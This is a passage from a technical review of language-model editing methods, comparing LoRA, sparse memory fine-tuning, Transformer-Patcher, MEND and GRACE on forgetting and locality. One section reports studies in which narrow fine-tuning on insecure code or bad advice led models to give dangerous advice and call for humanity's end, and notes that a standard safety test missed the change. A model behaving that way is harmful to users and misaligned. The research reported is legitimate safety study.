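A developer who fine-tunes all the weights can also return to the original model by keeping a copy of it. LoRA mainly reduces the storage needed to do this. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

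The guarantee covers only the model without its adapter, and removing the adapter also removes the correction. If one adapter holds 1,000 corrections, a developer cannot remove only the one that caused a problem. Switching the adapter on only for suitable questions would avoid some damage, but that requires a gate.

### Learning less and forgetting less

The best-known evidence that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on large amounts of code or mathematics. To measure forgetting, they averaged its scores on three tests of common sense and school science.

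After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and scored 54.5% on the general tests. With LoRA at rank 256, the model solved 22.4% of the problems and scored 61.7% on the general tests. LoRA thus preserved more of the model's general ability but improved its programming less.

LoRA's advantage almost disappeared on mathematics. After training on questions with worked answers, LoRA at rank 256 reached 63.4% on school mathematics, close to the 64.2% of full fine-tuning. After the longest training runs, the general scores were also close, at 56.7% for LoRA and 55.9% for full fine-tuning. LoRA's advantage was clearest after training on programming questions and answers, where rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming test and forgot less.

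In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues confirmed that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods learn the task equally well. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more.

To find out why, Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the weight matrices before and after training. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the strongest pieces of the original matrix slightly. LoRA added strong new pieces whose directions resembled none of the original ones, which they call intruder dimensions. In a set of runs with different learning rates, models with more intruder dimensions forgot more (rank correlation 0.97).

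Intruder dimensions seem to cause some of the forgetting. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%, so much of that forgetting was unnecessary for learning the task.

The most important exception for editing is sequential training. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model, on six tasks one after another. After each task, they merged the adapter into the model and started a new one. LoRA lost more performance on earlier tasks than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost the most. Each merged adapter added its own intruder dimensions. The model was small and the tasks were much broader than factual corrections, but the result contradicts the idea that training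 fewer weights is always safer.

All of these experiments measured capability retention and left locality untested.

### One new fact, then ten

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to editing in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts that it did not know, using rank-1 adapters on its feed-forward matrices. Before and after training, they asked it 21,036 factual questions, ten times each with different worked examples in the prompt. The original model answered 2,732 of them correctly all ten times.

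| New facts trained | Questions refused | Different answers given | Known facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,189 | 48,136 | – |
| 1 | 758 | 48,084 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 22,804 | 409 |
| 50 | 0 | 37,394 | 392 |
| 100 | 1 | 49,403 | 314 |

The last column counts questions that went from always right to never right. In every run in the table, the model learned at least 98% of the new facts.

Training the adapter on one question and its answer left almost all of the model's firm knowledge intact, but made the model much less likely to decline other questions. Across thousands of these, the original model declined about 15%, with replies such as "I cannot verify", while the trained model declined fewer than 4%. The adapter had probably learned to respond to the question format by supplying an answer, and nearly every test question used that format. An accuracy test would have missed much of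 this change.

With ten new facts, the model lost 15% of the facts it had always got right. It also began to repeat itself. Its most frequent answer changed from "Animalia", given 661 times, to "Alençon", a French town, given 9,393 times in about 210,000 responses.

The damage did not grow steadily with the number of facts, so the capacity of a rank-1 adapter cannot be the main cause. The training set-up probably contributed. Ten facts fit into one batch, so ten passes over the data took only about ten gradient steps, at a high learning rate. Larger sets contained more varied answers, which would make the adapter less biased towards any one of them.

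When Pletenev and colleagues mixed in ten facts that the model already knew for each of the ten new ones, the model gave a wider range of answers but lost 512 known facts instead of 409.

### Broad misbehaviour from a rank-1 adapter

Training can damage more than a model's factual knowledge. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly on unrelated prompts. In the first demonstration, GPT-4o was trained on code with security flaws. It then sometimes gave dangerous advice or called for the end of humanity in conversations unrelated to programming.

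The effect does not require a large change to the weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) credits *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025), among others, with showing that it persists even with a single rank-1 adapter.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment. They froze Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, added one rank-1 adapter and trained it on risky financial advice. During training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a second language model scored the replies. The share of misaligned replies rose sharply soon after training began, which replicated the main finding.

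Claims about how easily the effect can be reversed held up less well. At first, about 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to remove the effect, and further bad advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also ran a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, but it showed no strong sign of the change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed it.

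LoRA does not seem to limit the spread of misalignment to unrelated behaviour any better than full fine-tuning does. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares the two on Qwen2.5-32B. After training on bad medical advice, 25% to 29% of replies to broad questions were misaligned with LoRA, and 21% to 22% with full fine-tuning. Good medical advice produced at most 1% with either method. Insecure code produced broad misalignment with LoRA and almost none with full fine-tuning. Even a rank-1 adapter produced a rate of 10.4%. These comparisons come from single training runs, so the gap on medical advice may be noise, but they don't support the idea that freezing the original weights prevents the spread.

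Misalignment rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the judge and the score at which a reply counts as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues used one procedure for eight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. They also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These models became hardly any more misaligned, so training on a narrow topic was not enough by itself to cause misalignment.

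Such a small adapter may be powerful because the frozen model already contains most of what the behaviour needs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that bad examples from four unrelated domains act through a few shared directions in the model's internal vectors. It links these directions to a type of character. Removing them from the vectors throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on bad examples raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

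A rank-1 adapter adds multiples of one vector b to a layer's output. Depending on b's direction, the frozen layers that follow can turn a small addition into a broad change of behaviour. In that case, freezing those layers would not stop the edit from affecting unrelated behaviour.

Narrow training also leaves traces on text unrelated to the task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran random web text through 33 narrowly trained models and averaged the change in their internal vectors over the first five tokens. It then added a scaled-up version of that average to the models while they generated text. One model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista by pitching high-growth stocks. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned its task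 less well. The finding concerns narrow fine-tuning in general, so it does not show that adapters are worse than other methods.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

If LoRA causes trouble because every input passes through the trained weights, a natural remedy is to train weights that few inputs use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues did this with a memory layer in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Like a feed-forward layer, a memory layer stores keys and values, but it has many more of them and uses only a few for each token.

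Their model had 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers. A table of one million memory slots replaced one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. Each slot holds a key and a value. Teaching the model a fact takes five steps.

1. It fills a batch with 64 rewordings of the fact.
2. For each token, the memory layer compares a query vector with the keys, selects the 32 best matches and outputs a weighted sum of their values. Four separate lookups, called heads, do this in parallel.
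3. The method counts how often the batch used each slot.
4. It gives each slot a score that is high if the batch used the slot often and general text seldom uses it.
5. It takes a gradient step that changes only the values in the 500 slots with the highest scores. A mask sets the gradient to zero for all other slots, and the rest of the model stays frozen.

The score in step 4 is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which search engines use to find the words that distinguish one document from others. For slot i it is

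(c_i / C) · ln( (N + 1) / (n_i + 1) )

where c_i is the number of times the batch used slot i, C is the total for all slots, N is the number of background batches and n_i is the number of those that used slot i. Lin and colleagues took 1,000 background batches from general web text.

In an invented example, a batch about Grete Stern uses memory slots 10,000 times in all. One slot, which helps with grammar, accounts for 200 uses and also appears in 900 background batches, so its score is 0.02 · ln(1001/901) = 0.002. Another slot accounts for 50 uses but appears in three background batches, so its score is 0.005 · ln(1001/4) = 0.028. The second slot ranks far higher, although the batch uses it a quarter as often.

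This gives a form of locality that LoRA lacks. If no token in a question or its answer uses a changed slot, the model's output is exactly the same as before. This protection weakens as edits accumulate. 1,000 steps that each change 500 slots could change up to half of the table, or less if different facts use the same slots.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, one fact at a time. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. It also forgot less with the sparse method when it learned from a stream of Wikipedia passages.

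The percentages make the losses look larger than they were in absolute terms. The ordinary model scored only about 0.14 on NaturalQuestions, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 71% fall is a drop of about 0.1.

The methods also used different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. LoRA and full fine-tuning used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, while the sparse method used plain gradient steps. When Lin and colleagues trained LoRA with plain steps too, its best run lost only about a third of its NaturalQuestions score, but it scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method. When all three methods used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less than the others while learning about as much, so the choice of optimiser explains only part of the gap.

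### What makes the sparse method work

A memory layer does not prevent forgetting by itself. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch had used, the model learned no more than when they trained only the top 500, and it forgot more. It forgot much more still when they trained all its weights.

When the researchers ignored the background sample of general text and chose slots only by how often the batch used them, the model learned about as much but forgot more. The difference grew when they trained only 50 slots at a time. Forgetting also increased when they used the TriviaQA questions as the background, since these give little information about which slots other kinds of text use. Like replay and KL penalties, the method protects behaviour that resembles its background sample.

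One fact seems to require few slots. Lin and colleagues typically found between 100 and 500 slots that the model used both for every rewording of a fact and for the matching quiz question. For the name of the cat in the British comedy *Rising Damp*, they found 169, and training 25 was enough for the model to answer "Vienna".

The main practical obstacle is that most existing models lack the memory layer that this model had during its original training. A developer who wants to correct one of them would first have to add the layer.

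### Adding memory to an existing model

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, tried this with Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights. They inserted a memory with 16,384 slots into each of three layers and trained it on 50,000 chat responses so that it would work with the rest of the model. Then they trained on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam with four options per question.

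The memory replaced the original feed-forward layers in one version and worked alongside them in another. The researchers also tried scoring slots with a method based on KL divergence, which compares a slot's share of all uses in the batch with its share in the background text. The table includes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | MedMCQA | Perplexity | TriviaQA |
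|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Added memory, KL score | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF score | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Replacement memory, TF-IDF score | 35.5% | 16.5 | 20.7% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

With the KL score, added memory preserved nearly all of the model's performance on the two unrelated tests, while LoRA and full fine-tuning clearly reduced it. But added memory raised the medical exam score by 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With the original TF-IDF score, the model hardly learned anything. When training also adjusted the strength of the memory's contribution, the gain with TF-IDF rose to 2.5 points, with slightly more forgetting.

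Replacing the feed-forward layers damaged the model and taught it little. Lin and colleagues' model had been trained with its memory layer from the start, whereas here the replacement removed layers that an already trained model relied on. Goyal and colleagues had also replaced feed-forward layers in their earlier study of the same Qwen model. They reported less forgetting than with full fine-tuning, but which way of scoring slots worked better depended on the training questions.

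The replication therefore supports the claim that sparse memory forgets less, but not the claim that it learns as much. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as work in progress, with one small model, one subject and 1,000 test questions per measure. They also did not compare the methods at equal levels of learning. A LoRA run stopped at 36.9% on the medical exam might have forgotten less than the full run did, so the sparse method may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

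## Patches that learn when to act

Sparse memory fine-tuning limits damage by training memory slots that few inputs use. Huang and colleagues' Transformer-Patcher freezes the whole model, adds new neurons, and trains each one to activate only for the mistake it corrects. Its experiments use small models from before 2023, but they distinguish freezing the original weights from keeping the new neurons inactive on other inputs, which the usual claim about patches conflates.

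### One neuron for each mistake

A feed-forward layer outputs a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matches the incoming vector q. A patch is one more key-value pair in the last feed-forward layer:

FFN_p(q) = FFN(q) + a_p·v_p, where a_p = Act(q·k_p + b_p)

The patch key k_p and the patch bias b_p determine when the patch acts, and the patch value v_p determines what it adds. If the patch's activation a_p is zero, the layer's output is unchanged. A rank-1 LoRA adapter also consists of two vectors and adds b·(a·x) to a layer's output. A patch differs only in having a bias and an activation function, which together let it switch off.

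A wrong classification gets one patch. For a generated answer, the system adds one patch for each token the model gets wrong under teacher forcing, up to five per answer. If a model predicts "Juan" instead of "Hor" but gets the other three tokens of "Horacio Coppola" right, the edit needs one patch.

Huang and colleagues chose the last layer because no later layer can cancel the correction. In a test on BART, a model with six decoder layers, patches in the bottom two layers could not make effective edits. The share of rewordings that the edit also corrected rose from 74% in the third layer to 81% in the last. Using the last layer also helps with long sequences of edits. Patches there don't affect the vectors that enter the layer, so a given question and partial answer produce the same q after a thousand edits as before the first.

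### A patch in numbers

In the linear example, a correction for the vector (3, 4) also applied to (4, 3) at 96% strength. A patch can make the same correction with a key of (3, 4)/25 = (0.12, 0.16), a bias of −0.97 and a ReLU activation function.

- At the edited input (3, 4), the activation is 0.12·3 + 0.16·4 − 0.97 = 0.03.
- At the neighbour (4, 3), the sum is 0.12·4 + 0.16·3 − 0.97 = −0.01, so the activation is zero.

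A patch value of 1/0.03, or about 33, gives the full correction at (3, 4). At (4, 3) the output doesn't change at all.

This is perfect locality if (4, 3) represents a question about another photographer's husband. If it represents "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", the patch has missed a rewording it should have corrected. The patch would also miss any other rewording with the same similarity of 0.96, because this key and bias treat all inputs with the same q·k_p alike.

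Such a narrow margin also makes the correction's strength erratic. At (3.1, 4.1), very close to the edited input, the activation is 0.058, so the patch adds nearly twice the intended correction. Lowering the bias alone is therefore a poor way to silence a patch, but training can also change the key's direction.

### What each loss is for

Huang and colleagues start each patch with the key q_e/|q_e|², where q_e is the vector at the mistake, so that its first activation is 1. For (3, 4), this gives the key in the example. They then train the key, bias and value together on

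l_p = l_e + a·l_a + m·(l_m1 + l_m2)

with a = 1 and m = 10.

- The edit loss, l_e = L(y_e, p_e), is the model's ordinary loss on the desired answer y_e, given the patched model's output p_e. It teaches the patch what to add.
- The activation loss, l_a = exp(−q_e·k_p − b_p), falls as the patch responds more strongly to its own mistake. With ReLU, a patch that is off at the mistake gets no gradient from the edit loss, so it could not learn without this term.
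- The first memory loss, l_m1 = S(M·k_p + b_p − β; k), keeps the patch off elsewhere. M is a matrix of stored vectors from other examples, one per row. The function S(v; k) takes the exponential of every entry of v and averages the k largest results, with k = 1,000. Training therefore concentrates on the stored vectors that come closest to activating the patch.
- The margin loss, l_m2 = S((M − q_e)·k_p − γ; k), widens the gap between the patch's response to its own mistake and its response to the stored vectors. (This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text has an extra b_p, which doesn't fit its description of the loss.)

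The linear example shows why the system needs both memory losses. Suppose the only stored vector is (4, 3), and k = 1. With ReLU, β and γ are zero.

| | Key (0.12, 0.16), bias 0 | Key (0.12, 0.16), bias −0.97 | Key (−3/7, 4/7), bias 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the edit (3, 4) | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Activation at (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation loss l_a | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Memory loss l_m1 | 2.61 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
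| Margin loss l_m2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| l_a + 10·(l_m1 + l_m2) | 36.1 | 20.5 | 14.0 |

Lowering the bias reduces l_m1 but leaves the margin loss at 0.96, because it lowers the response to both inputs equally. Turning the key away from (4, 3) reduces both losses while keeping the patch at full strength on the edited input.

The turned key, (−3/7, 4/7), is the weight change that met both requirements in the linear example but also shifted the output at (4, −3) by −3.43. In a patch, ReLU cuts that response to zero. But the opposite vector, (−4, 3), activates the patch at 3.43, more than three times as strongly as the edited input does. The losses don't prevent this unless the stored vectors include a similar one. As with replay and KL penalties, the protection depends on which examples are sampled.

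### Nearly silent is not silent

The exact zero in the example comes from ReLU. The models in the experiments use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that returns small negative numbers for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.17. A patch with GELU therefore still changes the output when it's meant to be off. If the example patch with the bias of −0.97 used GELU and were rescaled to give the full correction at (3, 4), it would shift the output by about −0.32 at (4, 3) and by about −10 at the perpendicular vector (4, −3), where the original linear correction didn't change the output.

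Training has to push the patch's input much further below zero to avoid this. GELU returns about −0.004 at −3, which is why Huang and colleagues set β to −3, with γ = 3. But neither constant is a hard limit in their formulas. Because exp(v − β) equals exp(−β)·exp(v), setting β to −3 only multiplies l_m1 by about 20, and setting γ to 3 only divides the margin loss by about 20.

In practice, the patches barely activated on mistakes other than their own. On BART, the average size of a patch's activation was 6.78 at its own mistake, 0.10 at mistakes on random test questions, and 0.00 at mistakes from earlier edits, some of which were among the stored vectors.

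More recent work also found that an added neuron needs an off state. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, installed one new association in a single spare feed-forward unit of a model the size of GPT-2 small. The target token rose from rank 578 to rank 1, and the loss on held-out text increased by only a quarter of one percent. But in models whose activation function is always positive, such a unit is never off, so the association appeared everywhere and the edit needed a second part to counteract it.

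### Results on BERT and BART

Huang and colleagues tested Transformer-Patcher on two models they had trained: BERT-base, a 110-million-weight classifier that checks FEVER claims, and BART-base, a 139-million-weight model that answers zsRE questions. They corrected the models' own mistakes, whereas earlier work had usually invented new answers. They ran 20 separate sequences per model, in which the original BERT made about 63 mistakes and the original BART about 139.

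The table gives the results for BART. "Edits kept" is the share of all corrections that still hold at the end of the sequence, and "test accuracy kept" is the final accuracy on unseen questions divided by the original accuracy. KE and MEND use a second network to compute weight changes.

| Editor | Edits that worked at first | Rewordings corrected | Edits kept | Test accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
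| Fine-tuning, last layer | 100% | 58% | 30% | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 100% | 68% | 43% | 91.0% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights, KL penalty | 100% | 68% | 39% | 92.5% |
| KE | 9% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 41% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer-Patcher | 99.9% | 82% | 99% | 99.6% |

The patches did better than fine-tuning on retention and rewordings. The gap in test accuracy almost disappeared on BERT, where fine-tuning all weights kept 99.4% of it and Transformer-Patcher kept 100%. Fine-tuning kept 83% of the edits there, while Transformer-Patcher kept all of them.

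The last column is weak evidence of locality, because accuracy doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another, and the original BART answered only 23.1% of the test questions correctly. The fine-tuning baselines were also at a disadvantage, since they trained on each mistake to completion before moving to the next.

### Why MEND and KE collapsed

KE comes from De Cao and colleagues, and MEND from Mitchell and colleagues. Both are hypernetwork editors, in which a second network learns in advance how to turn a correction into a change to the model's weights. MEND starts from the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix W is a column times a row, δ·uᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The hypernetwork takes in u and δ, returns altered versions ũ and δ̃, and changes the matrix to

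W_new = W − α·δ̃·ũᵀ

This keeps the hypernetwork small. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, it needs 20,000 inputs instead of the 100 million numbers in the full gradient.

The hypernetwork learns by practising edits.

1. It receives a correction and computes new weights from the original ones.
2. The training loss measures whether the edited model gives the right answer to a rewording, and how far its predictions on an unrelated input have drifted.
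3. A gradient step improves the hypernetwork.
4. The next practice edit begins again from the original weights.

The hypernetwork is therefore never trained on a model that has already been edited. The first real edit changes the model's gradients and the effect of any given weight change. Each inaccurate edit then moves the model further from the one the hypernetwork was trained to edit. Huang and colleagues found that both editors worked for the first few corrections but soon stopped producing valid ones. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the same explanation.

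Tests on larger models gave similar results. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, found that MEND did well on GPT-J after one edit and much worse after ten, while Transformer-Patcher stayed stable. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues call MEND "completely unusable" in sequential editing, whatever the batch size.

One remedy is to retrain the hypernetwork as the model changes. Huang and colleagues rejected this because each retraining took hours. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested retraining across 8,000 zsRE edits, made in groups of 20.

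| Successful edits after 8,000 | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND, retrained for each new group | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| RLEdit | 89.4% | 84.4% | 71.1% |

RLEdit, their own method, also uses a hypernetwork but trains it on whole sequences of edits, with a loss that includes earlier corrections. The collapse therefore came from training the hypernetwork only on the original model, and hypernetworks can avoid it. But keeping the edits does not ensure that other behaviour is preserved, and RLEdit did not preserve it in the CounterFact test by Liu and colleagues.

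### Frozen weights without the memory losses

The most informative experiment removes parts of the training loss. Every version in the table freezes all of BART's original weights and adds the same kind of patches.

| Version of Transformer-Patcher | Rewordings corrected | Edits kept | Test accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 82% | 99% | 99.6% |
| No margin loss | 82% | 94% | 98.4% |
| KL penalty in place of both memory losses | 69% | 49% | 71.0% |
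| Neither memory loss | 94% | 21% | 15.4% |

Without the memory losses, the frozen and patched model kept 15.4% of its test accuracy, which fell from 23.1% to about 3.6%. Fine-tuning all the weights kept 91.0%. BERT lost less accuracy, but the patched model without memory losses again kept less than the fine-tuned one, 84.4% compared with 99.4%.

Freezing the weights and adding a few neurons does not by itself protect a model's unrelated behaviour, and can damage it much more than fine-tuning does. The design of the patches suggests why. Huang and colleagues start the patch values large so that one neuron can outweigh the rest of the layer. The activation loss then makes the patch respond more strongly, and without the memory losses, nothing stops it from responding to other questions too. Their activation plots show patches responding to many mistakes that other patches were meant to fix.

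The same version corrected the most rewordings, 94%. A patch that responds broadly activates on more rewordings and more unrelated questions, so the memory losses improved locality but somewhat reduced generality.

The KL penalty was a poor substitute because it tended to switch patches off altogether. A patch's average activation on the mistake it was meant to fix was 1.12 with the KL penalty, compared with 6.78 with the full loss.

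### CaliNet, which adds neurons without a memory loss

Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, had already tried adding neurons to a frozen model. Their system, CaliNet, adds a small feed-forward layer alongside an existing one:

FFN′(q) = FFN(q) + GELU(q·K_c)·V_c

CaliNet's new keys, K_c, have no bias, and its loss contains no penalty for responding to other inputs. It trains 64 neurons together on 100 facts, or 256 on 1,000, using several wordings of each fact, rather than assigning a neuron to each mistake. With the 220-million-weight version of T5, it corrected 82% of 100 facts and 71% of 1,000, compared with 87% and 78% when all the weights were trained.

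Dong and colleagues write that training only the new neurons "will not affect the storage of other knowledge". The frozen weights do stay the same, but the added layer acts on every input and can still change any answer. Their evidence on this point is limited. One test measured how well the model filled random gaps in sentences about the corrected facts. The model improved, as one would expect on text close to the training data. A better test used quiz questions outside the corrected set, after further fine-tuning on question answering. Accuracy fell by less than one point on both datasets.

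Yao and colleagues later measured the share of unrelated predictions that stayed the same after a single edit. On GPT-J, CaliNet left 12% unchanged on zsRE and 3% on CounterFact. On a T5 model with three billion weights, the figures were 72% and 28%. CaliNet was designed to edit groups of facts, so single edits put it at a disadvantage. Still, the results fit the ablation of Transformer-Patcher: added neurons that are not trained to stay inactive on unrelated inputs can change most of a model's other answers.

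### Two thousand corrections in a row

Huang and colleagues also ran all the BART mistakes as one long sequence. The original model made 2,766 of them.

| | Transformer-Patcher | Fine-tuning, all weights, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 2,308 | 2,821 |
| Rewordings corrected | 81% | 69% |
| Edits kept | 97% | 14% |
| Test accuracy kept | 94.8% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy kept on training questions | 91.2% | 93.6% |

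Transformer-Patcher needed fewer edits than there were original mistakes, because earlier patches also corrected some later mistakes. Fine-tuning needed more, because it introduced new mistakes. By the end, the fine-tuned model had lost 86% of its corrections.

But the model fine-tuned with a KL penalty kept more of its accuracy on other questions, which is the measure the usual claim is about. Huang and colleagues suggest that the test questions differ too much from the edited ones to benefit from the corrections, or that the patches slightly overfit the edits. Accumulated leakage would also explain the result. Transformer-Patcher lost 0.4% of its test accuracy over about 139 edits and 5.2% over 2,308, roughly in line with the number of patches.

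After 998 edits to BERT, the patched model had kept all its test accuracy and nearly all the edits. Fine-tuning with the KL penalty also preserved test accuracy, but it kept only 16% of the edits.

### The costs of patching

The memory losses need stored vectors, and the main experiments used 40,000. Each vector has 768 numbers, so together they hold about 31 million, more than a fifth of the number of weights in BART. The system uses them only to train new patches, so they do not slow down the model's answers. Using as few as 5,000 vectors lowered performance only slightly.

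Finding a suitable source for the vectors is harder. Huang and colleagues took them from the data they had used to train each model for its single task. A developer correcting a general chatbot would need a sample that covers everything the chatbot is used for.

The model also grows with every correction. The long runs made BERT 1.4% larger and BART 4.5% larger. Each BART edit took nearly two patches on average. At that rate, 1,000 edits would add about 0.2% to a model with eight billion weights and 4,096 dimensions, and 100,000 edits would add about 18%.

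Training time is a more immediate problem. A Transformer-Patcher edit took 7 seconds on BERT and 19 on BART. In tests by Yao and colleagues, ten zsRE edits on GPT-J took about 30 minutes, compared with one minute for fine-tuning a single layer. Transformer-Patcher was the slowest of the nine editors they timed. *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2024) left it out of its 1,000-edit test on Llama 2 because of the resources needed to train and run it.

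Huang and colleagues suggest using patches temporarily. A developer would patch each mistake as soon as it appears, later fine-tune the original model on all the accumulated mistakes, and then remove the patches. This would complement breadth-first fine-tuning, which works best when corrections can wait for the next batch. The fine-tuning could still change unrelated answers.

### Tests on larger models

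Results on larger models are much less favourable to the patches. Yao and colleagues made single edits to GPT-J and counted how many predictions stayed the same. Transformer-Patcher left 96.2% unchanged on zsRE but only 8.4% on CounterFact. Fine-tuning one layer did worse on both, at 37.2% and 1.0%.

The difference may arise because the locality questions for zsRE come from a separate collection, while those for CounterFact are about neighbouring facts. In the last layer, the vector at the end of a prompt largely represents the word the model is about to produce. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The native language of Montesquieu is" both lead to "French", so a patch in that layer may receive nearly the same vector for both. Consistent with this explanation, 91.5% of predictions stayed the same when Yao and colleagues asked about other attributes of the edited subject, which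 usually have different answers.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformer-Patcher with fine-tuning on four models. The paper's locality score is 100% for an unedited model.

| Locality | CounterFact: fine-tuning | CounterFact: Transformer-Patcher | zsRE: fine-tuning | zsRE: Transformer-Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
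| GPT-2 XL | 77.6% | 88.2% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-J | 92.2% | 87.8% | 99.0% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.8% | 62.7% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.9% | 79.8% | 99.6% | 94.7% |

The patches were more local on the two smaller models, and fine-tuning was more local on the two larger ones. Fine-tuning was more reliable in all eight comparisons. On Qwen3-8B with zsRE, it succeeded on 99.7% of edits, compared with 88.7% for Transformer-Patcher.

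These results conflict with the earlier ones on GPT-J. On CounterFact, Chen and colleagues measured 87.8% locality for Transformer-Patcher, where Yao and colleagues had measured 8.4%. The figures for fine-tuning differ even more, at 92.2% and 1.0%. With gaps that large, the settings and test evidently affect measured locality more than the choice between a patch and fine-tuning does, and neither study supports a general ranking of the two.

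## Patches with an explicit gate

The neurons in Transformer-Patcher activate to varying degrees, and with a smooth activation function they never switch off completely. With an explicit gate, either the patch acts on an input or the original model runs unchanged. This guarantees locality, which fine-tuning cannot do, but only for inputs that leave the gate closed. If an unrelated input opens the gate, the patch can still change the model's output.

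### Keys, values and radii

In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) attach a patch of this kind to one layer of a frozen model. GRACE keeps a codebook, which is a list of entries with three parts each.

- The key k_i is the vector that entered the layer when the model made a mistake.
- The value v_i is a vector that replaces the layer's output. Up to 100 gradient steps train it to produce the desired answer.
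- The radius ε_i sets how far the entry's influence reaches.

When a vector h enters the layer, GRACE finds the nearest key k_i and returns

v_i if |h − k_i| < ε_i, and f_l(h) otherwise

where f_l is the original layer. In models that generate text, GRACE makes this replacement only at the last token of the prompt.

A new correction changes the codebook in one of three ways. Here, d is the distance from the correction's vector to the nearest key, and ε_0 is the radius of a new entry.

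- Add: if the codebook is empty or d > ε_i + ε_0, GRACE creates a new entry with radius ε_0.
- Expand: if d is smaller and the nearest entry already gives the desired answer, GRACE increases that entry's radius by ε_0.
- Split: if d is smaller and the desired answers differ, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to d/2, so that the two zones don't overlap.

The table follows an invented stream of four corrections with ε_0 = 1 and vectors of only two numbers.

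| Correction | Vector | Distance to nearest key | Operation | Radii afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To whom was Grete Stern married?" | (3, 4) | – | Add | Stern 1 |
| A question about a singer's voice | (9, 1) | 6.7 | Add | Stern 1, singer 1 |
| "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" | (3, 5.5) | 1.5 | Expand | Stern 2, singer 1 |
| A question about another photographer's husband | (4, 3) | 1.4 | Split | Stern 0.7, singer 1, other photographer 0.7 |

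The rewording lies outside the first radius, so it needs its own correction. Expanding the radius to 2 fixes it, but the zone now also covers (4, 3), the question about the other photographer. Suppose the original model answered that question correctly. The patched model now answers "Horacio Coppola", and a user reports the error. The fourth correction is a split, which repairs that answer but shrinks Stern's radius to 0.7. The rewording, at a distance of 1.5, is outside the radius again, so the model repeats its old mistake. A codebook can therefore lose a correction even though none of its values has changed.

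### What a closed gate guarantees

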